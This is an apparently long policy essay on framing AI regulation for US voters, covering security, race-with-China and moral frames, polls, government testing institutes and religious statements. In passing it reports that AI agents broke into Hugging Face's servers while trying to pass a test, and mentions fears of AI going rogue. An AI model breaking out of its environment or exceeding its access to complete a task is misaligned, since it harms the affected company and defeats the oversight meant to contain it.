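One security frame is about misuse, the risk that a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state will use an AI model to attack computer systems or make a weapon. The obvious response is to test what models can do before release and to control who can use the most dangerous ones. On this view, an AI company is a bit like an explosives maker, and the government watches it because its product would be useful to people who want to do harm.

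The other national security concern is that China will win the race to build more powerful AI and gain a lasting military and economic advantage. In this view, American AI companies are national champions, and any rule that slows them down helps China. People who use this frame often want faster data centre construction, more military spending on AI and fewer regulations.

Some policies suit both the misuse frame and the race frame. Export controls on advanced chips keep dangerous abilities from a hostile state and also slow a competitor. But a law that delayed each new model by three months for testing would be sensible under the misuse frame and reckless under the race frame.

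People who believe the United States is in an AI race with China disagree about whether to sell it chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the Biden administration used the race to justify sweeping export controls in October 2022, hoping to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas) before the United States. The Trump administration used the race to justify removing regulations and selling American technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

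Opponents of testing laws have also used the race frame. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that the tactic's effectiveness is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

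Transformer argues that China mostly isn't racing towards AGI. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but Chinese developers have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

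This is decent evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but a weaker reason not to worry about China, because a government that only wanted to spread AI through its factories and armed forces could still become a more dangerous rival. The misuse frame also does not depend on a race, since a foreign intelligence service could attack a power station with a model a year behind the best.

### Two institutes change their names

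In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. Britain went first, on February 14, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with government defence scientists and cybersecurity experts, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the department were dealing with those subjects. He kept one important part of the safety frame, warning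 that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the renaming mainly changed how the UK presented existing work to the public and foreign governments.

The US AI Safety Institute's renaming on June 3 was odder, because the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped "safety" without adding "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulations had come in "under the guise of national security". He was attacking roughly the strategy that security-minded campaigners recommend.

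The same statement listed the centre's security duties. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would compare American AI with that of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign systems. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The list doesn't mention bias or loss of human control. It combines the two security frames, since the same office would check American models for dangerous abilities and defend their makers against foreign rules.

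Critics disliked both changes. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry, saw the British one as a turn towards military uses of AI. She welcomed the prospect of the British institute investigating the dangers of such uses, including the risk that an enemy could extract sensitive training data from a model. But she feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The British announcement gave her some reason for concern, because it included a new agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth and public services. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations.

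Carvao (2025) interpreted the American change as a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was more positive in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie argued that the institute's core mission had survived under a new name because lawmakers, companies and the public supported it across party lines.

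Events have matched MacKenzie's argument more closely on testing. In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements to evaluate models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a change of direction by the White House. The agreements meant that every major American developer of frontier models was taking part voluntarily, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, and companies sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could look for dangerous abilities.

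The administration was also considering mandatory reviews, reportedly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In June, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, and the law firm DWT (2026) thought the resulting tests might build on the centre's evaluations. In August, the White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but made it voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

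Carvao also worried about public accountability, where the record is worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework more than a month after finishing it.

### How Americans can want both to lead and to slow down

Polls seem to show both that most Americans want the United States to win the AI race and that most would put safety first. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). 72% gave a score of 6 or more, and 37% gave a 10. Scores for concern about China taking the lead were almost identical, at 72% and 38%.

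RAND's survey questions didn't require anyone to rank AI leadership against anything else, so they don't support its conclusion that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that many people care about leadership more because of the technology's opportunities than because they want to beat China.

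A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. The combined 77% roughly matches the earlier survey, but counting only the 43% would make support appear to have fallen sharply.

The table compares these answers with those in *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll that didn't mention China and asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first.

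| Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership scores 6 or more out of 10 (RAND) | 72% | Not reported | Not reported |
| US leadership is extremely or very important (Pew) | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| US leadership is at least somewhat important (Pew) | 77% | 69% | 86% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 76% | 80% | 73% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by 20 points on whether American leadership in AI is very important but by only 7 on safety versus innovation, and with a sample that small the 7-point gap could be due to chance. Republicans don't seem to value innovation much more than Democrats do.

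A majority of voters can favour leading in AI while a majority also favours safety. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 60 care about both, 15 care only about leading, 20 care only about safety, and 5 care about neither. A poll about leadership would find 75% in favour, and a poll about safety would find 80%. If a third poll made people choose, and 40 of the 60 who care about both chose safety, safety would win by 60% to 35%. If a slightly different question led only 30 of them to choose safety, the result would be 50% to 45%, and a journalist would call the country split even if nobody's values had changed.

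Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans favoured it than opposed it. The article gives no percentages by party, so the size of the gap is unclear. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, majorities in both parties wanted stricter rules even if those made American companies less competitive, and majorities in both also wanted to slow China's progress.

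Respondents to a Politico poll in September 2026 were more divided. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump voters in particular prioritized staying ahead of other countries.

The two polls asked people to give up different things. Someone can favour stricter rules while doubting that they would end America's lead, but a question about slowing down makes that loss harder to ignore. According to the Pew survey, only 12% of Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI, and 36% think China is ahead. Many respondents may therefore have seen no lead to give up.

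People can also reasonably want AI to slow down without wanting their own country to go first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view. A question about slowing down together with China might get a very different answer from one about slowing down alone. Campaigners should be suspicious of any poll that doesn't distinguish between the two, and of polls whose sponsors have a stake in the result. For example, a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns on AI and copyright sponsored the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

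### An early experiment on the arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether messages about the race could change the opinions those polls measured. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first, a nationalist article, quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

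Participants then rated how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other.

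Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because everyone, including the control group, had already read about an arms race in the opening text, so the experiment didn't compare people who had seen the race frame with people who hadn't.

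The Hawking article's failure is puzzling, because it also warned of a catastrophic war. Perhaps an appeal to common humanity distracted readers from the cost of racing, or perhaps Musk was a better messenger, or perhaps chance made one article look better than the other. I would not design a campaign around the difference, especially since Musk's political reputation has changed so much since 2019. -->

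### Winning conservatives

The strongest evidence that security language persuades conservatives is the conduct of a Republican administration. It came to office hostile to AI regulation and removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute, but within a year it was signing agreements to test models before release, citing national security. In Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, messages about weapons also did better with Trump voters than with other groups.

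But the administration may have been responding to a new model's hacking ability rather than to the security framing. Officials would have a reason to test a model that is very good at hacking, whatever campaigners called the problem. Lutnick's complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security" also suggests that conservative officials can recognize and resent the use of security arguments to promote regulation.

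The evidence about voters is thinner. Pew's 20-point gap shows that Republicans care more about American leadership, but that is a reason to oppose rules as well as to support them. In the climate experiments, an article that framed climate change as a security issue mostly annoyed the conservatives it was meant to attract. The frame may work better for AI, because many of those readers rejected climate change itself, while most Republicans already accept that AI is risky. Most Republicans also support safety tests, so it may be more useful to ask whether a security frame would make them care more about the issue, or help them keep supporting tests when someone argues against a testing bill.

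A security framing could easily strengthen the opponents' best argument, which is that rules will help China win the AI race. Conservative men in Engagious's focus groups raised that objection unprompted, and a campaigner who warns that Chinese hackers might use an American model reminds the audience of China. A message about criminals and terrorists might avoid the problem. An experiment could test this by showing Republicans the same bill with a warning about Chinese hackers, a warning about terrorists or a plain safety argument, and then presenting every group with the objection about China.

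### Keeping liberals

Democratic voters don't seem to be put off by talk of national security. In the Pew survey, 69% said it was at least somewhat important for the United States to lead in AI. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration after the Hugging Face break-in used security arguments. A law that tests models for help with bioweapons also gives liberals little to object to.

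The losses are more likely among campaigners than among ordinary voters. People who work on discrimination by AI systems have less reason to support an institute that has announced it will not focus on bias. Experts such as Khlaaf and Carvao might otherwise defend government testing, but they distrust it when it comes with military partners or a promise to win a race. These people are few, but they write the briefings and attend the hearings. As with Frame C in the imaginary electorate, losing them could weaken the coalition more than losing the same number of ordinary voters.

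Only 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. A campaign built on the race would also start with little enthusiasm among the young.

Liberals may also object to who gets the power. Security measures usually strengthen the executive branch, and *Trump and AI* found that 4% of Democrats approved of how Trump was handling AI policy, while 86% disapproved. Liberals might support a power to block dangerous models in principle and still hesitate to give it to his officials, particularly if those officials can use it in secret. Republicans could have the same worry about a Democratic president. The misuse frame would therefore probably lose little liberal support if the law spells out what officials may do, and more if people have to trust officials to use the power well.

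### Reducing the risk

The case for government testing is that defence, energy and intelligence agencies understand weapons and foreign hackers better than a software company does. The American centre's remit includes developing tests with these agencies. Testing a model with its safeguards weakened shows what someone who stole it or got around its safeguards might be able to do with it. If the results are bad, the company can fix the model or limit access before anyone is harmed.

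These tests might not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so a government review just before release would have come too late or never happened. To prevent such accidents, someone has to check how companies contain their models during development. The safety frame draws attention to that problem, which a frame about hostile people tends to leave out.

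Testing can also fail because it is voluntary or because outsiders can't judge it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the executive order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since a published list of hacking tests could help attackers or help companies train their models to pass. But those reasons don't explain why the public can't see what counts as a failure and what happens to a company whose model fails. In any case, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

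The measures that follow from the race frame are harder to defend as ways of reducing risk, but there is a serious argument that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. If American companies are twelve months ahead, they can spend six months on extra tests and still be first, which they couldn't do with a three-month lead. On this view, export controls give companies more time for safety work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a related case for an alliance of democracies that would scale up quickly while limiting its rivals' access to chips.

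The argument that a lead in AI gives a country time for safety work holds only if someone uses the time that way. Export controls might widen the lead without loosening rules at home, but removing tests to go faster sacrifices the safety work the lead was supposed to allow. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that hurried adoption could weaken national security directly, because armed forces would come to depend on systems that make mistakes and that enemies can compromise.

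Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop formal limits on acceptable risk during the Cold War, while the United States was in a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. So a government can compete with a dangerous rival and still decide in advance how safe its technology must be. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Starr's limit was for power stations and the race was for weapons. The same AI model may write a company's emails and help its country's hackers, which makes it harder to hold civilian uses to strict limits while rushing national security uses.

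A rival can also respond by loosening its own rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against deregulating to win the race, and cites scholars who think the race has shaped Chinese regulation as well. One of them, Angela Huyue Zhang, suggests that China's lenient rules may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If the United States cut six months of testing and China did the same, the gap between them would stay the same, and both would be using systems they understood less well. If China didn't follow, the United States would gain six months, but whether that made anyone safer would depend on how its companies used the time.

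## AI risk as a moral problem

The argument that America must not fall behind China persuades people who weigh one danger against another. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to build a machine that nobody can control has no more reason to build one just because China might. Moral language therefore appeals to campaigners, but it is risky because people who refuse to trade safety for American leadership may also refuse the concessions a bill needs to pass.

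### Moral language and moral conviction

People on either side of the AI debate can use moral language without holding a moral conviction. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm campaigned against California's testing bill, calls developing AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children". People can also hold a moral conviction without mentioning morality. An artist who thinks it is wrong to make pictures with AI may object to how much water data centres use, then switch to copyright on learning that the water figure was exaggerated.

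Researchers therefore need to measure moral conviction separately from language, and they do this in two main ways. One is to ask people directly. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) asked people how closely their positions on a technology were connected to their "core moral beliefs and convictions" and to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong.

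The other way is to ask what would change their minds. People show consequence insensitivity if they would still oppose something when its benefits were great and its risks small. They show quantity insensitivity if they think a little of it is as wrong as a lot. They show universalism if they think it would be wrong everywhere, even in a country where everybody accepted it.

The two methods can classify the same person differently. A doctor who opposes a diagnostic program because she believes it kills patients, and who feels strongly that this is wrong, would score high on the direct questions. But if a good trial showed that the program saved lives, she would change her mind for the same moral reason. Her opposition is moral in origin but isn't a moral conviction in the strict sense, because it depends on the program's harms and benefits. A campaigner can bargain with her much more easily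 than with someone who would reject the program whatever the trial found.

### Dignity, justice and duty

Moral arguments about AI differ in whom they describe as wronged, and different political groups tend to make them.

| Moral frame | The wrong | Who usually voices it | What they usually ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and the sacred | Treating people as replaceable, or a machine as a god | Catholic, evangelical and Jewish leaders, including many conservatives | Human control, and limits on machines that surpass people |
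| Justice and discrimination | Biased systems that deepen existing inequality | Civil rights groups and progressive nonprofits | Audits, transparency and protection from discrimination |
| Duties to children and workers | Profiting from children's loneliness or workers' replacement | Parents' groups, family-policy conservatives, and populists in both parties | Liability, age limits and disclosure of layoffs |

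The groups' concerns overlap. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, both talk about what AI will do to workers. Religious leaders often mention discrimination, and civil rights groups talk about human dignity.

Civil rights groups and religious leaders also both call AI a tool, but the religious leaders allow that it might one day stop being one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Innovation Framework* (2025), which calls for technology to work for "communities historically pushed to the margins", lists "AI Is a Tool, Not the Solution" among its four core values. Christian and Jewish leaders who met in Rome that October said AI could serve humanity only by remaining a tool. The difference matters because someone who is sure that AI is only a tool has little reason to worry about losing control of it.

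### How many people object on principle?

The main evidence that some people hold moral convictions about AI comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. They began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and measured how much moral language the headlines about AI contained. They found levels comparable to those for vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies well known for attracting moral opposition. Moral language about AI rose sharply after the launch of ChatGPT. However, headlines show how journalists write, which may differ from what readers believe.

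The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, romantic companions and legal work. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers that showed consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism, but they usually justified their opposition in practical terms, like the artist with the water figures.

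If more than half of the opponents of every use were insensitive to consequences, they would make up between 22% and 44% of Americans for the most unpopular use and between 3% and 6% for the least unpopular. Even these shares may be too high for some uses, because in an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four cases.

Another problem with asking people to imagine that AI is safe and beneficial is that some may not accept the premise. A person who has heard companies promise safe products may answer "I would still oppose it" and mean "I wouldn't believe you". That person might respond to evidence from a source they trusted, and so would be easier to win over than the answer suggests.

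The researchers found that a single underlying factor best explained attitudes to the different uses. Roughly, people who objected to AI art more than others did also tended to object more to AI lawyers and AI companions. The researchers interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI that people have before they weigh particular risks.

Another survey seems to contradict this. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, with each person rating 12. Average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. The shares of people who thought a use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability predicted its average rating very accurately. This looks much more like people judging each case on its merits.

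Both findings can be true because one describes differences between uses of AI and the other describes differences between people. Suppose Ann rates AI art 3 out of 7 and AI scheduling 6, while Ben rates them 1 and 4. Both rate scheduling three points higher than art, so the use matters. But Ben also rates each use two points lower than Ann does, and a single factor captures this sort of difference between people. The factor could reflect a moral sentiment or something more mundane, such as their experience with AI. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people with more experience found AI uses more acceptable.

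Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether moral attitudes predict behaviour. They invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on the earlier moralization measure used AI 42% less. Moral conviction may not have caused this difference, since people who had never found AI useful may have both disliked it and avoided it.

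The main limitation of these surveys for frontier AI is that they asked about using AI for things like pictures, companionship and legal advice. People who object to those uses might support almost any restriction on the industry. But a law requiring companies to test whether their models can help with bioweapons would do nothing about AI art, so people who think AI art is wrong may not feel that it addresses their complaint.

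### What voters think of a pope and an investor

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested moral statements on voters more directly. The survey, conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, reached almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states. It included unattributed quotations from five well-known men, presented in random order.

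| Source of the quotation | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and undermines America | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | The United States should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

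Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him, while only 18% disagreed with Altman. Voters therefore seem to prefer hearing about scientific progress to hearing that they have a duty to pursue it.

The pope's quotation came first and Andreessen's came last, but both were moral, so the ranking doesn't show that a moral frame works best. The quotations also made quite different claims. The pope asked developers to build systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", a request that commits nobody to a law and that few people would want to oppose. Hawley made a sweeping accusation. Andreessen combined a historical judgement, a dismissal of the risks and a moral duty, and a voter who rejected any one of these might have rejected the whole statement.

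The researchers could have isolated the effect of the frame by telling everyone that companies should test powerful models before release, then giving each of two groups a different reason. They could have told one group that testing would prevent expensive accidents and the other that it is wrong to expose people to dangers they haven't accepted. They would also have needed to ask participants whether they supported a law.

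Removing the names stopped people from simply supporting their own side, but it also means the 60% doesn't measure the pope's influence. Some voters would have liked the statement more with his name on it, and others less, as happened with party leaders in the climate experiments.

The same survey has better evidence that concern for children crosses party lines. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children. In an experiment, each respondent heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions, and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability for harms to children. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports of their own votes "with a grain of salt", but they assigned the positions at random, so they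 can still compare how respondents reacted to each one.

This shows that the policy is popular, but not that talking about children makes other policies popular. Asked which harms should lead to major fines or penalties for an AI company, 70% of respondents chose persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% giving instructions to a terrorist, and 69% an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant. If voters already want to punish the last two as much as the first, a campaigner may not need to mention children in an argument about frontier AI.

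The institute had publicly warned against preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws, and Toscano had signed a letter to Congress opposing it. The researchers say they worked to keep the wording neutral, and some respondents even accused them of favouring the industry.

### Testing the language of justice

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran experiments on the justice frame. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling people that AI should advance justice and giving concrete examples of discrimination. In one example, police use software that decides where to send patrols based on past arrest rates. Black neighbourhoods have high arrest rates partly because police have patrolled them heavily, so the software sends still more police there.

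The experiments involved 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, so most of the data predate the wide use of chatbots. Researchers randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing. They then asked about bias in AI, support for various policies, confidence that society could reduce bias, and how much people cared about the issue.

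Explanations of AI bias had modest effects on what people believed. After a message that AI results "echo" the bias in society, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75%, too little to distinguish from chance. Agreement rose by 6.5% when the message described AI as echoing the interests of the powerful. The belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 4% after a message that AI "amplifies" bias.

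The second wave compared messages based on three values. The fairness message said that all people should have what they need to do well, the rights message that all people have fundamental rights, and the justice message that all people must be treated impartially, fairly and reasonably. All three then blamed companies for putting profit above the public interest and ended by demanding accountability. This tests a frame better than comparing the pope's quotation with Andreessen's, because most of the content stayed the same.

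FrameWorks Institute recommends appealing to justice because its justice message helped people see that biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes. But that message also contained more about these harms than the other messages did. It referred to "historically oppressed communities" and described AI as causing "disproportionate harm" to Black, Brown and low-income communities. Readers who then agreed that biased AI harms racial minorities may have been repeating what they had just read, and the appeal to justice itself may have had no effect.

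The institute tested 32 messages. If it compared each with the control group on only five outcomes, it made 160 comparisons, and about eight would appear significant by chance alone. Its published graphs cover beliefs about AI but not support for policies, and they don't separate the results by party. So a campaigner can't learn from them whether the justice frame would attract Republicans, drive them away or merely please Democrats who already agreed.

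The strategy could also weaken the case for rules on frontier AI. FrameWorks advises communicators to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data and to add that it isn't conscious. The institute counts it as a success that, in interviews and focus groups, people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured and the conversation moved to harms that humans could control.

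But a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were trying to pass a test, and they could harm the company whether or not they were aware of anything. If the FrameWorks messages reassure people about loss of control for a bad reason, they may reduce concern about a real danger. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments left open whether stories about present harms reduce that concern. The FrameWorks interviews suggest that they may, at least when the message also denies that AI is the kind of thing that could take over.

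The two campaigns could still support the same laws. FrameWorks asked people about independent assessments of AI systems and about requiring companies to investigate problems with their products. Safety campaigners want similar measures, but they would have assessors look for different problems.

### What religious leaders have asked for

Religious leaders have campaigned on AI with increasing confidence since early 2025. That May, two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore had served on his evangelical advisory board. *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, by Perrigo, reports that they wanted powerful tools to cure diseases but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They suggested a council to consider what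 AI should do as well as what it can do.

In their letter, the pastors mixed moral language with the safety and security frames. They told Trump that Divine Providence had chosen him to guide AI, and they also accepted that the United States was in a race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They asked only that the victory not come "at any cost". People who frame AI risk as a moral problem can therefore still accept the race argument, though the pastors may have done so to get a hearing from a president who believed in it.

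The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, sent the letter to journalists. This suggests that some of the religious activity came from cooperation with safety campaigners rather than a separate movement, though it doesn't make the pastors' concern insincere.

On October 23, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement at a summit in Rome. They said people, made in the image of God, have inherent dignity, and they called for AI to be accurate, transparent and respectful of privacy. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their warning that people must refuse to worship AI "no matter its achievements". They also drew a "moral red line" against developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until people agree it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

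A month later a broader group wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose an attempt to override state AI laws through a defence bill. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), was signed by Mat Staver, founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel, more than a dozen rabbis, the head of a Buddhist initiative on AI and several leaders who work on racial justice. They asked for protection for children, workers and victims of fake sexual images, but not for tests of frontier models. Most of their argument was about who should decide, and they thought state governments often understand people's needs better because they are closer to them.

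Moore signed the first two of these documents. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition signed the last two. Because of this overlap, the number of statements makes religious engagement look somewhat broader than it was. A pastor's views also aren't necessarily good evidence of the congregation's.

The most authoritative religious statement came in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026). It is Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, and it is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). By choosing that date, Leo presented AI as a successor to the industrial revolution.

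The encyclical's five chapters and 245 numbered points cover the ethics of AI, work, truth and power. Pope Leo XIV warns of "new forms of dehumanisation" and insists that no machine can replace humanity (LaPresse, 2026). He bases his judgements on four principles of Catholic teaching: human dignity, the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity (summarised in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). Subsidiarity means leaving decisions to the smallest or most local body that can make them well, which resembles the November letter's case for state laws.

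Pope Leo presented the encyclical in person, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended. Leo was evidently willing to talk to people who build the technology, which suggests that someone can speak of dignity and still be open to compromise.

### Why conviction helps and hinders

Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite earlier research linking moral convictions to political engagement and collective action, which are useful to a movement, but also to anger, intolerance of opponents and unwillingness to compromise. People with strong moral convictions tend to see their position as a fact, so compromise makes little sense to them. They may even reject procedures for settling the dispute, which is a problem for anyone proposing a regulator.

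In three experiments with 4,756 Americans, Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested whether moral messages produce these convictions. The messages opposed either crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. The moral messages said the technology would harm people, restrict their freedom or treat them unfairly. The practical messages said it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read a neutral description.

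Moral and practical messages were about equally persuasive. Each reduced support for hiring algorithms by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, a far larger effect than climate messages usually have, perhaps because few people had firm opinions about the algorithms. But the moral messages increased the extent to which people said their view was a matter of right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the practical ones slightly reduced it.

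The third experiment, with 1,015 people, also measured compromise. Participants answered questions about two imaginary candidates for mayor. Both candidates agreed with them about the algorithm, but only one was willing to make concessions. Participants answered similar questions about two managers. Finally, they played a game for real money. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and was told that the other player held the opposite view. They could make a deal only by choosing the same policy, and the closer that policy was to the other player's position, the more of the money that player received.

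Those who had read the moral message were more favourable to the uncompromising candidate, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the game, they offered the other player 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group did, enough to move an average person to about the 56th percentile of stubbornness. The effect is real but small, and some other measures of compromise didn't change as the researchers predicted.

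The advantage of practical messages is less certain than it looks. In the game, people who read the practical message offered about as much as the control group. The difference between them and people who read the moral message was about 0.10 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Concluding from the game that practical messages leave people more willing to compromise than moral ones do would be the error that Data Colada described. The direct comparison between the two messages did favour the practical one on two of the four questions about candidates and managers.

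Unlike the practical messages, the moral ones also made people say that the issue was more important and more central to them. Many Americans support rules on AI without caring much about them, so a campaigner might accept a little more stubbornness to gain supporters who write letters. But Kodapanakkal and colleagues didn't measure letters or votes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

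Oldemburgo de Mello worries most about the stubbornness of AI's critics, and complains in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) that they are staying out of important discussions. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about the technology. A critic could answer that the companies have far more influence over policy than the people who boycott them, and that refusing to take part is one of the few ways ordinary people can apply pressure.

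### A licence to build advanced AI

Suppose Congress considers a bill that would require companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. To get one, a company would have to pass safety tests, report incidents and keep a working way to shut its systems down. Someone worried about accidents would see this as a great improvement on having no rules, but someone who thinks it is wrong to build advanced AI at all would object that the state was permitting companies to do something wrong.

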